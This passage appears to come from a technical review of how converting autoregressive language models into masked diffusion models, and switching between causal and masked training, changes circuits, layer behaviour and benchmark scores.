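Dream has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B, so its training could begin from an exact copy of Qwen's weights. Ye and colleagues then trained it on masked prediction with bidirectional attention, keeping Qwen's one-place offset. They also changed how much each blank counts. In their loss, the weight of the masked token at position $n$ is

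$$w_n = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\,:\,x^i \neq \text{MASK}} p\,(1-p)^{|n-i|-1},$$

where $p$ controls how quickly the influence of a visible token fades with distance. With $p = 0.5$, a blank whose only visible tokens are its two neighbours gets a weight of 0.5. If the only visible tokens are three places away on either side, the weight is 0.125. Training therefore concentrates on blanks that nearby text can fill. Qwen had already learned to predict from nearby text on one side, so the weighting may itself encourage reuse of Qwen's circuits.

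In a preliminary experiment, Ye and colleagues converted a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and trained a second model of the same size from scratch. The converted model's loss started high, which they attribute to the switch to bidirectional attention, but it stayed below the second model's loss throughout 200 billion tokens of training.

Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, had developed the basic recipe, including the one-place offset, and used it to turn LLaMA-2-7B into DiffuLLaMA. They also proposed a way to soften the switch, by opening the attention mask at random and a little at a time. *UNIFUSION* (2026), which converts models using random replacement tokens instead of [MASK], gives a formula for such a schedule. At update $k$, a position can attend to each later position with probability

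$$\gamma_k = \min\{1,\; k/K\},$$

so attention is fully bidirectional after $K$ updates. For DiffuLLaMA, however, Gong and colleagues opened the whole mask at once, and they trained for only about 65 billion tokens. The model lost far more ability than Dream did. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 18.5, compared with 45.4 for LLaMA-2. Some of the differences between DiffuLLaMA's circuits and LLaMA-2's may therefore reflect damage and not adaptation.

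The way the mask changes during conversion affects the results, even when the final mask is the same. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) converted three models to fill in blocks of 32 tokens. One method applied the final mask immediately, another opened it at random, and a third enlarged the blocks in stages. The staged method gave the best average scores for all three models, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. *Efficient-DLM* also fills in small chunks, explicitly to keep the original model's left-to-right knowledge.

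### Four tasks and an entropy test

Kong and colleagues compared Qwen with Dream, and LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA, on four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete a sentence with the right one of two names.
- **Greater-Than:** continue a text such as "The bridge opened in the year 1962. It closed in the year" with a later year.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target. For a target of 21 and the numbers 3, 5 and 12, one answer is 3 × (12 − 5).
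- **Semantic infilling:** restore a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence.

They wanted to know whether conversion treats tasks differently when the answer depends on later text as well as earlier text. To sort the tasks, they used a masked diffusion model to compute

$$\Delta H = H(x^t \mid x^{<t}) - H(x^t \mid x^{\setminus t}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the model's uncertainty about token $t$ when it sees only the text before it, and the second is its uncertainty when it sees all the other text. A positive gap means that later text helps, and Kong and colleagues call such a task globally constrained. Countdown and semantic infilling are in this group. IOI and Greater-Than had no positive gap, which makes them prefix-dominant. Dream and LLaDA produced the same grouping.

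The grouping depends heavily on where the blank is. In IOI, the missing name ends the text, so the text before it is the same as the text around it, and the gap must be zero. The same is almost true of Greater-Than, where only the rest of the year can follow. IOI also has a single blank, which Dream predicts from the last visible token. This is very close to what Qwen learned to do, except that earlier positions can now attend to later ones. If conversion preserves circuits on any task, it should therefore do so on IOI.

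For each pair of models, Kong and colleagues chose 500 examples per task that both models answered correctly. They then kept each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges and computed the attribution depth. Qwen and Dream have 28 layers, numbered from 0, and the two LLaMA models have 32.

| Task | Models | Accuracy before → after | Solved by both | Edge overlap | Depth before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
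| IOI | Qwen → Dream | 95.6% → 90.2% | 86.1% | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 97.2% → 87.6% | 84.9% | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen → Dream | 96.2% → 91.8% | 88.4% | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 94.3% → 83.2% | 78.9% | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 23.6% → 47.7% | 20.3% | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 25.3% → 32.2% | 20.1% | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
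| Semantic infilling | Qwen → Dream | 63.2% → 75.3% | 51.3% | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 64.0% → 69.5% | 51.1% | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In both families, conversion lowered accuracy on the two prefix-dominant tasks and raised it on the two globally constrained ones. Ye and colleagues found similar gains on planning problems, where Dream solved 81% of small Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21% for Qwen.

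Conversion also changes the depth of the computation much more on Countdown than on IOI. On IOI the computation stays in the middle and later layers and moves slightly deeper, while on Countdown its average position moves almost 12 layers earlier in both families. The Countdown shifts are much larger than the sampling noise. When Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts, the interval for the Qwen–Dream shift was 11.1 to 12.2 layers. They conclude that conversion preserves inherited circuits where these suit the task, and recruits early layers where the model has to coordinate information from the whole sequence.

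### How well the results fit the task split

Edge overlap between Qwen and Dream does not follow the split. Semantic infilling, a globally constrained task, has higher overlap than IOI, although their uncertainty intervals overlap. In component overlap, IOI resembles Countdown. Of the 100 most important heads and MLPs in each model, Qwen and Dream share about 19 on IOI and 17 on Countdown, compared with 68 on Greater-Than and 60 on semantic infilling. In the LLaMA family, edge overlap ranks the tasks as the hypothesis predicts, but all four values are below 0.1.

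The overlap also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Kong and colleagues repeated the IOI analysis with a harder corruption that swapped the roles of the two names already in the prompt. The overlap rose from 0.193 to 0.390, or about 561 shared edges. With that corruption, IOI would rank above semantic infilling, as predicted. But since this choice alone can double the overlap, a difference of 0.03 between tasks means little. The depths for IOI changed by less than 1.5 layers, and Dream's circuit was still deeper than Qwen's.

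The main evidence for dividing the tasks into two groups is therefore depth, but the depth shifts form more of a gradient than two groups. Greater-Than, a prefix-dominant task, moved 4.3 layers earlier in Dream and 5.6 layers earlier in DiffuLLaMA. Kong and colleagues call these shifts mild, but the DiffuLLaMA shift is more than half as large as that model's shift on semantic infilling.

The results for semantic infilling are also inconsistent. The main analysis, in which Dream filled in the phrase over three steps, gives a depth of 3.8. A separate test that varied the number of steps gives 10.6 for two steps and 10.7 for four. It is hard to see why three steps should differ so much from both. If the second set of figures is right, the shift is only about 3 layers. Greater-Than, the prefix-dominant task, shifted 3.8 layers when Dream used four steps, so it would have changed more than semantic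 infilling, the globally constrained task.

In semantic infilling, if Qwen reads the sentence in its normal order, it predicts the missing phrase before reaching the words that follow, whereas Dream has access to those words from the first layer. This extra input could explain part of the difference in depth, regardless of what training did to the circuits.

That leaves Countdown as the clearest case, though the average may hide two separate clusters of computation. Kong and colleagues list the top 30 edges for each model. For Countdown, 14 of Dream's edges are in the first two layers and 16 are in layers 21 to 27. Qwen has two at the bottom and 28 in layers 20 to 27. Twelve edges appear on both lists, most of them near the output. Judging by these lists, converting Qwen into Dream added new connections at the bottom to Qwen's late circuit more than it moved the computation.

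However, the lists are inconsistent with the reported overlaps. If the lists show the 30 strongest edges, 12 shared edges would give a Jaccard index of at least 0.14 when each model keeps 50 edges, but the highest value Kong and colleagues report for any number of edges is 0.041. The same inconsistency appears for LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA on IOI, where 20 of the 30 listed edges match. The lists and the overlaps must be based on different rankings of the edges, so the near-zero overlap on Countdown is weaker evidence of replacement than it seems.

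The choice of examples also matters most for Countdown. Dream solved about 1,190 of the 2,500 puzzles, but the analysis used only the 507 that Qwen also solved. This leaves out the roughly 685 puzzles that only Dream solved, which account for Dream's improvement. If conversion built a new way of planning, those puzzles would be the best place to look for it. Using only shared successes makes the comparison cleaner, since neither circuit reflects failed attempts, but the results describe only the easier part of the task.

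### What the ablations add

On IOI, Kong and colleagues disabled the edges that Qwen's and Dream's circuits share, and accuracy fell to 28.1%. When they disabled an equal number of random unshared edges, accuracy stayed at 92.4%. This is their best evidence of preservation because it shows that a modest overlap can include the connections that matter most.

The result is less informative if the random edges did not come from Dream's own top 1,000, because most other connections in a large model make little difference to any one task. The shared edges may also matter for every task, like the components that all six of Li and Subramani's circuits shared. Disabling the same edges while the model does Countdown would test this.

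In the Countdown ablation of Dream, the converted model, zeroing the top-ranked heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while doing the same to random dimensions or to layers 16 to 24 left it at 89.4%. The 91.2% baseline is puzzling because it matches neither Dream's 47.7% accuracy on all the puzzles nor the 100% it should score on examples selected because both models solve them. There is also no matching test on Qwen. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so zeroing them might damage Qwen just as much, in which case the result would not be evidence that conversion changed the mechanism.

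The components behind IOI also changed more than the stable depth suggests. Of Qwen's 30 listed edges for the task, 18 run from an attention head straight to the output. Dream has three such edges, and 19 of its 30 connect one MLP to another. Kong and colleagues also projected each component's output onto the vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. Many of Qwen's late heads promote first names, such as "Dan" and "Ben", while two prominent MLPs in Dream promote "Browser" and "Kremlin". DiffuLLaMA still has heads that promote names. Dream's IOI circuit seems only partly preserved, since some crucial connections remain but much of what surrounds them has changed.

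Kong and colleagues see a wider pattern in which conversion spreads the work of a few specialised components across more of the model. The evidence is strong only for Qwen. On Greater-Than, the average gap between a component's top two tokens falls from 3.1 in Qwen to 0.09 in Dream. In LLaMA-2, the gap was only 0.11 before conversion to DiffuLLaMA, so there was little specialisation to lose.

### Dream's layers still behave like Qwen's

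Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found much more continuity. They studied Qwen2.5, Dream and LLaDA, and measured how far each layer turns the vector that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{sim}_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changes the vector's direction. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and then declines. Neither Qwen nor Dream has such a plateau, and Dream's profile follows Qwen's closely across all layers. In LLaDA's early layers, the vectors at neighbouring positions are much alike, while in Qwen they differ noticeably at every depth. The same is true of Dream, even after training on masked prediction for hundreds of billions of tokens.

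Goel and colleagues then removed layers to see how much each model depended on them. They chose the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passed the vector directly to the next layer. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
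|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA still kept about 74% of its score without eight of its 32 layers, a quarter of the network. The difference therefore cannot be due to the other models having only 28 layers, which makes six layers a slightly larger share of each.

Goel and colleagues infer from Dream Base's scores that conversion made the model somewhat more tolerant of missing layers, but they compare Dream Base with an instruction-tuned Qwen. Dream's own instruction-tuned version lost more than Qwen's did when four layers were missing. Dream Base's scores are also erratic. On one coding benchmark, it kept 48% of its score without two layers and 91% without three. These results give little reason to think that conversion made Dream more like LLaDA.

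They also do not show that masked prediction caused LLaDA's plateau, because LLaDA and Qwen also differ in data and architecture. Testing whether it did requires training models from scratch under matched conditions.

### How both findings can be true

Kong and colleagues traced the computation behind particular answers, while Goel and colleagues measured the total change that each layer makes. The content of a layer's update can change while its size stays the same. Suppose the vector entering a layer has length 10, and the layer adds an update of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is then 10/√109, or 0.96. If conversion replaced the information in that update with information about Countdown's target number, but left its length and the right angle unchanged, the similarity would still be 0.96.

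Two models can have similar profiles but different activations, because Goel and colleagues compared each layer with the next layer in the same model, not with the corresponding layer in the other model. They also averaged over every token in their prompts, and most of what a layer writes is unrelated to the answer to any one task. EAP-IG excludes whatever stays constant between the clean and corrupted prompts, so it can detect a large change in a small part of the residual stream that these averages could miss.

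Skipping a few early layers in both Dream and Qwen could connect the two findings. If Dream does more of its computation for Countdown in the early layers, this should reduce its performance more than Qwen's on Countdown but not on IOI. Goel and colleagues did not test either task.

LLaDA also complicates the idea that masked prediction needs early layers for global coordination. Its early layers change the vectors least, and it still performs well without several of them, yet it beat Qwen on all three of Ye and colleagues' planning tasks. These results don't contradict the idea, since small updates can carry important information, but they make a circuit analysis of LLaDA on Countdown worthwhile.

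### Conversion that holds the old representations in place

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, tested how much a converted model needs to change. They converted Qwen3 models and added a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\bigr),$$

averaged over all layers and positions. Here $h_{\text{old}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the uncorrupted text with causal attention. The extra term penalises the new model for moving its activations away from the old ones.

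This restriction improved performance on programming problems. After 200,000 steps, the share solved in at least one of ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Peng and colleagues could also freeze the larger model's token embeddings and all its MLPs without lowering its score, so the attention modules alone could learn what the new objective required, at least for writing code.

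Doubling the restriction's strength, $\lambda$, from its best value of 10 cut the success rate on a single attempt from 18.0% to 11.3%. Applying the restriction only to the lowest third of the layers gave a ten-attempt score of 25.0%, about the same as without it, while applying it only to the middle or upper third gave more than 31%. One possible explanation is that conversion has to change the early layers and can keep the later ones, as Kong and colleagues' results suggest. Another is that the early layers stay close to the original even without the restriction.

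The improvement may have another cause. The frozen model sees the tokens that the new model has to predict, so its activations at masked positions contain information about the answers. Matching those activations gives every layer of the new model extra training, which could help even if preserving the old representations did not. Because Peng and colleagues imposed the similarity, their results show that a converted model can work well with its old representations, but not that Dream or DiffuLLaMA kept theirs.

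### The task-compatibility hypothesis

Kong and colleagues offer the task-compatibility hypothesis as a working explanation. It proposes that inherited computation stays useful for behaviours that depend mainly on earlier text, while tasks that need coordination across the whole sequence may require more reorganisation. This fits the contrast between IOI and Countdown.

The four tasks differ both in where the relevant text is and in how well the models already did them, so they cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Qwen and LLaMA-2 already scored at least 94% on the two prefix-dominant tasks, but only about 25% on Countdown and 64% on semantic infilling. Training tends to change a model most where its predictions are poor, so the circuits for IOI may have survived because they already worked, regardless of where the relevant text was. A fair test would include a prefix-dominant task on which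 Qwen scores poorly and a globally constrained task on which it scores well.

Another test could still require the model to choose between two names, but put the deciding evidence after the blank. In "Priya and Tom left the office, and [MASK] took the keys from Tom", the name after the blank rules out Tom. If Dream solves this version in earlier layers than standard IOI, the position of the evidence matters even when the skill is the same.

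Neither test would show which part of the conversion caused the change, and Kong and colleagues leave that question open. Separating the effect of the objective from the effects of the attention mask and the data would require at least three training runs that start from the same copy of Qwen and use the same text, learning rate and number of steps.

| Run | Objective | Attention | Compare with | What the difference shows |
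|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Next-token | Causal | Original Qwen | Effect of the new data and further training |
| B | Masked | Causal | Run A | Effect of the objective and its [MASK] symbols |
| C | Masked | Bidirectional | Run B | Effect of opening the attention mask |

Run B is feasible because *From AR to Diffusion* (2026) describes a conversion method with strictly causal attention. The remaining combination, next-token prediction with fully bidirectional attention, would not work because the model could read the token it has to predict. Each run would need at least two random seeds.

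If Countdown's attribution depth already falls in run A, the data is responsible. This is plausible because Dream's training text included a lot of mathematics and code. A fall that first appears in run B would point to the objective, and one that appears only in run C would point to attention. In that last case, the apparent effect of the new objective would come mostly from letting each position attend to later text.

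## Switching between causal and masked training in controlled experiments

Several groups have run parts of such a comparison on models of up to about a billion parameters, which are small enough to train many times. Most study encoders, models that read a whole text with bidirectional attention and that developers use to classify or search documents. Encoders learn by masked prediction, usually with a fixed share of the tokens hidden, while decoders learn by next-token prediction. In this section, causal training means next-token prediction with a causal attention mask, and masked training means masked prediction with bidirectional attention. Switching between them therefore changes both the objective and the attention mask.

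### What masked training builds from nothing

Catruna and Radoi's matched models have one to three attention layers and no MLPs. Each test text consists of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, with some positions masked in one of the copies. The induction score is how much the repetition raises the log-probability of the correct token, in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

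One-layer causal and masked models scored close to zero. In models with two or three layers, induction appeared abruptly after 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, somewhat earlier in the masked models. The two-layer masked models ended with a score of 4.13 when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second, an order that a causal model cannot handle.

The circuit behind these scores has two pathways. In the first layer, one head attends from the blank to the token on its left and another attends to the token on its right. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the matching place in the other copy and copy the token there. Catruna and Radoi tested the first-layer heads in versions of the models without normalisation layers, which are easier to analyse. They replaced each head's output with its average over texts without repetition. The three two-layer versions scored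 3.5 to 3.9 nats when intact. Removing the previous-token head in this way lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. In all three, the two reductions add up to more than the whole score because both removals disrupt the same copying step.

In a conflict test, the two pathways supported different answers. The blank appeared as X [MASK] Y, while elsewhere the text contained X A Q, which supports the answer A, and J B Y, which supports B. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability, with a difference in log-probability between −0.01 and 0.32. When both passages supported A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. Removing the previous-token head moved the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head moved it towards A, so either pathway can shift the answer by itself.

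Masked training produces a weaker pathway from the left than causal training does. When Catruna and Radoi hid the four tokens to the right of the blank, the two-layer masked models scored 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for the causal models. With both sides visible, the masked models scored 4.39, nearly twice their one-sided score, because masked training had also taught them to use evidence from the right.

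The masked circuit also forms its query differently. Since a blank initially holds no information about its neighbours, the query has to come from what the first-layer heads wrote there. Catruna and Radoi split each induction head's attention score into the contributions of earlier components. The largest contribution always came from matching a first-layer head's output at the blank with the same head's output at the source. This match contributed 2.7 to 8.3 logits, while every other term contributed less than 2.4.

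This suggests that if a model with a causal induction circuit switched to masked prediction without Dream's one-place offset, it could keep its previous-token head, which already writes the information required for the new query. The induction heads would have to learn to read their query from that head's output. The next-token heads would be new, because no head can attend to the right under a causal mask. Catruna and Radoi did not test such a switch.

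Masked training also produced an internal estimate of the share of masked tokens in the whole text, which a next-token model has no use for. After the first layer, a linear predictor could recover this share from the vector at a single position, explaining 82% to 91% of the variance. The models use this estimate. Adding masks far from a blank, with the nearby text unchanged, made their predictions less certain. Copying the component that encodes the estimate from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one reproduced about 40% of that effect on average (13% to 88% across six models).

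### Redundant early layers

Goel and colleagues found that LLaDA's early layers hardly change the vectors that pass through them, but could not tell whether masked prediction was the cause. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*. They trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, one with next-token prediction and one with masked prediction, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at different layers.

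| Model | Similarity among first four layers | Similarity among last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Next-token | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The masked model's early layers are more similar to one another than the next-token model's, but its late layers are less similar. Each figure averages 16 values, the number of cells in a four-by-four grid, so the averages seem to include each layer's perfect similarity to itself. Leaving those values out would widen the early-layer gap, with averages of 0.84 for the masked model and 0.76 for the next-token model. But the comparison uses only one model of each kind, and two runs with different seeds might also differ.

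Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, gives some independent support. Conzelmann and colleagues found that the masked model did best when they deleted more weights from the early layers. At higher levels of pruning, the next-token model did best when they deleted more from the late layers. They found the same contrast between LLaDA and Llama-3.1-8B, a next-token model with a nearly identical architecture.

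In the first half of LLaDA's layers, one entry of the vector is up to five times as large as the next largest at every position in the text, but the small masked model has no such outlier. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the small model's size. Much of the similarity between LLaDA's layers comes from this entry. Setting it to zero reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a sample of mathematics problems from 83% to zero, whereas the equivalent change lowered Llama's accuracy by only four points. The experiment with the small pair is therefore decent evidence that masked training makes early layers more redundant, but it does not explain the most extreme form of that redundancy.

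Dream's similarities follow Qwen's instead, as Goel and colleagues also found, so in this respect a model's initial training mattered more than its final objective.

### Removing the causal mask before any retraining

An older experiment, *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024), changed the attention mask before changing the objective. To turn finished next-token models into encoders, it first let every position attend to every other without changing any weights. It then trained the models for 1,000 updates to predict masked tokens, using the same kind of offset as Dream and changing only small add-on matrices. The training text came from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen before, so the updates should have taught them little beyond how to use text to the right of each position.

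To see what the activations contained at each stage, they trained a linear classifier to mark the phrases in a sentence, a task called chunking.

| Model | Causal attention | Mask removed, no training | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 86.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.2 | 78.2 | 91.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 85.7 | 91.2 |

Removing the mask lowered the two LLaMA models' scores by about ten points. Each score comes from a classifier trained afresh on the new activations, so the information had become harder to extract and had not merely moved to another direction. Training for 1,000 updates, with 32 passages in each, then raised the scores above their original level. The original weights stayed frozen throughout, so most of the old computation must have remained usable under bidirectional attention once the add-on matrices had corrected its inputs. On a broad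 benchmark of text embeddings, Llama-3-8B scored 44.0 with the causal mask, 30.6 without it and 48.8 after training.

Removing the causal mask did little harm to Mistral. BehnamGhader and colleagues compared its activations with and without the mask on a few Wikipedia paragraphs and found them very similar at almost every layer, while those of the LLaMA models differed sharply. They speculate that Mistral's developers used some bidirectional attention in pretraining, though this is unconfirmed. If so, pretraining had already prepared the model for the switch, which its developers may not have planned.

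In these results, some of the disruption at the start of a conversion comes from the unfamiliar inputs that the new mask lets in, and it disappears after very little training. A comparison made that early could easily mistake it for the loss of a circuit, so a difference has to outlast this initial disruption to count as a change of mechanism.

### A temporary causal phase

Touchent and de la Clergerie switched a model to causal training for longer, then switched it back to masked training. They started from ModernCamemBERT, a 22-layer French encoder that they wanted to adapt to medical text. One copy trained causally on 10 billion tokens and then returned to masked training for 1 billion. Another copy used masked training throughout on the same text. Both finished models have the same architecture and use bidirectional attention.

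The copy with the causal phase did better on all eight French medical tasks. Its average F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, was 61.6, versus 58.9 for the other copy. For English models, the advantage was only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English starting model had already seen medical text, which left less for the causal phase to improve.

The two French copies have an overall CKA divergence of 56.5%, only modestly above the 49.7% that a change of seed produces, but the difference due to the causal phase is concentrated near the bottom of the network. Touchent and de la Clergerie divided the divergence between the two copies by the divergence between seeds at each layer. The ratio was close to 1 in the middle and upper layers, because those layers change a great deal in any further training. It was far higher in layers 0 to 7. Their introduction gives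 a ratio of more than nine for these layers, but their detailed analysis gives a range of 5 to 44, so nine cannot be the minimum for every layer. Ratios this large also depend on the divergence between seeds being small. If two seeds differ by 0.5% at some layer, a 10% difference between the objectives gives a ratio of 20, even though most of what the layer represents is unchanged.

To find out whether these early changes matter, they repeated the training with some layers frozen.

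| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Causal phase, then masked | 61.6 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen in the causal phase | 59.3 |
| Layers 8–14 frozen in the causal phase | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen in the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the early layers during the causal phase removed most of the benefit, while freezing the middle layers removed little. The last row shows that the early layers had already learned what was necessary by the time masked training resumed.

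Touchent and de la Clergerie did not run a control that froze layers 0 to 7 in the copy that used masked training throughout. A model may learn the vocabulary of a new field in its early layers, in which case freezing them would hurt under any objective. The causal phase also supplied more training signal from the same text, since it scored every token, while the masked baseline scored only 30% of them for most of its training. The benefit might come from this extra signal and have little to do with predicting from left to right.

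The changes lasted when masked training resumed. After the first 1.5 billion tokens, the divergence between the two copies changed by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion, by which point the masked phase was about as long as the causal one. The advantage on three of the tasks also persisted through longer masked phases, but it fluctuated more. It was 2.5 points after the shortest phase and 1.3 points after the longest.

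However, copying the early layers into another model does not transfer the benefit. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied blocks of layers from the model with the causal phase into the one without it, then tested the result on classifying clinical cases. The two original models differed by 7.1 points on this task. Copying the early layers lowered the score by 0.9 points, copying the middle layers raised it by 2.5 (about 35% of the gap), and copying the late layers lowered it by 0.4. The early layers probably produced signals that the other model's later layers could not use. The changes to the early layers may have mattered mainly because of what they let the rest of the network learn.

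They also tried the reverse on Gemma-3, a decoder with 270 million parameters, training it on masked prediction for 10 billion tokens and then returning it to causal training for 1 billion. It diverged by 26.3% from a copy that skipped the masked phase, compared with 67.2% for a French encoder of 350 million parameters after its causal phase. One explanation they offer is that causal training erases more because it scores every token, but they note that the two models also differ in family and language. There is no seed-noise figure for Gemma. In the smaller French encoder, changing the seed alone produced nearly twice Gemma's divergence, so the raw percentages are weak evidence of which phase had the more lasting effect.

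### Two studies that seem to disagree

If a short phase of causal training can improve an encoder, a decoder might be a good starting point for building an encoder. Two large comparisons of this approach reached opposite conclusions.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained encoders and decoders in matched pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens. They then trained each finished model on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens. The switched models did not catch up with those trained on that objective from the start. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the decoders scored about the same before and after the extra masked training. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, higher than the 88.2 of a decoder with 400 million. The extra training did improve the decoders' document retrieval. At 400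 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4, slightly below the encoder's 42.2.

Encoders that switched to next-token prediction fell further behind decoders as the models grew. At 68 million parameters they roughly matched the decoders on a set of mostly generative tasks, but at 1 billion they trailed by more than six points. Part of that trend may come from the training budget, because the largest models received only a third of the 50 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters, the converted encoder scored lower than the decoder on school mathematics problems (18.9 versus 32.0) but higher on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (37.0 versus 27.0), where the decoder was barely above guessing. The converted encoder seems to have kept an encoder's strengths while learning to generate text.

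Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, found that causal training followed by masked training beat masked training alone. They trained models of 610 million parameters for 42,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens, and varied how many of the steps were causal. The best mixture for most tasks was 10,000 causal steps followed by 32,000 masked ones. It scored 87.9 on classification and 67.8 on question answering, compared with 87.0 and 62.8 for masked training alone. Most of the gain in question answering comes from one of three datasets, whose scores varied widely between runs. Longer causal phases did worse than masked training alone on question answering but remained competitive on other tasks.

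In a second experiment, closer to Weller's, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave a finished causal model and a finished masked model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, another 22,000 steps of masked training, about 52 billion tokens. The causal model's MNLI score rose from 75.5 to 84.0, overtaking the masked model's, which rose from 82.6 to 83.3. The causal model also finished slightly ahead in retrieval and in labelling names, but about a point behind in question answering.

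Both groups gave a finished decoder about 50 billion tokens of masked training and tested it on MNLI, but only one saw the gap close. The main difference is how much causal training came first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' masked phase was half as long as the causal phase before it, while Weller and colleagues' was one-fortieth as long. Weller and colleagues' 400-million-parameter decoder also started closer to its encoder on MNLI, about three points behind compared with seven in the other study.

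Weller and colleagues offer another explanation, that causal training learns more from a small amount of text because it predicts every token, an advantage that should fade as the amount of text grows. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results support the first part. After 5,000 steps, their causal model scored 78.6 on classification and their masked model 72.5, but by 40,000 steps the masked model was ahead. Their results only partly support the second part. They repeated the comparison with budgets of 12,000, 22,000 and 42,000 steps, with about a quarter of the steps causal each time. As the budget grew, the advantage of this mix over masked training alone fell from 5.0 points to almost nothing in retrieval, but rose from 2.3 points to 3.0 and then 5.0 in question answering. All three budgets are at least twenty times smaller than Weller and colleagues', so the advantage in question answering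 may still disappear with more training.

### Order, duration and the layers affected

Token counts can be a misleading measure of a phase's length because masked training scores predictions for only some tokens. The table instead gives the number of scored predictions, calculated from the reported token totals and masking rates.

| Switch | Scored before the switch | Scored after | After as share of before |
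|---|---|---|---|
| Causal to masked (Weller and colleagues) | 2,000 billion | 7.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Masked to causal (Weller and colleagues) | about 590 billion | 50 billion | 8% |
| Causal to masked, finished model (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues) | 100 billion | 21 billion | 21% |
| Causal to masked, best mixture (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues) | 24 billion | 30 billion | about 130% |
| Causal phase to masked (Touchent and de la Clergerie) | 10 billion | 0.15 billion | 1.5% |

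The last row counts only the causal phase, not the encoder's original pretraining. By this count, the two studies of finished decoders differ by a factor of about fifty, which makes their different results less surprising. It is also less surprising that the effects of the causal phase persisted in the French encoder, because even when the masked phase had as many tokens as the causal phase, it had only about 15% as many predictions to undo the changes.

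But the number of predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Weller's encoders made proportionally far more predictions after the switch than the decoders did, yet at 1 billion parameters they remained well behind on generative tasks, while the decoders nearly closed the gap in retrieval. Some abilities may transfer between the objectives more easily than others. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the objectives' order. Doing so would require comparing a causal-then-masked run with a masked-then-causal run on the same tasks, with the same number of scored predictions in each phase.

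A model can also catch up in performance while keeping traces of its earlier training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues showed that a former decoder can perform like an encoder, and Touchent and de la Clergerie showed that an encoder can retain traces of a causal phase through billions of tokens of masked training. Like Weller and colleagues, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured only performance, so neither study shows whether the models' earlier circuits were preserved, supplemented or replaced.

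Three studies suggest that the effects of changing the objective are most distinctive in the early layers. Masked training makes these layers more redundant in Conzelmann and colleagues' small pair, and a causal phase leaves its most distinctive changes in layers 0 to 7 of the French encoder. Kong and colleagues also found Dream's new computation for Countdown in the early layers. However, the studies measured different things, and the French encoder's middle and upper layers also changed heavily, though about as much as they would have under masked training. Catruna and Radoi's circuit may explain why the early layers stand out. Heads that collect neighbouring tokens have to act before the heads that search for a match, and a causal mask disables every head that attends to later tokens, so an encoder entering a causal phase would have to rework its early layers first. Touchent and de la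 Clergerie did not examine individual heads in the French encoder, so this explanation for the changes in layers 0 to 7 is still a guess.

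## Supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning

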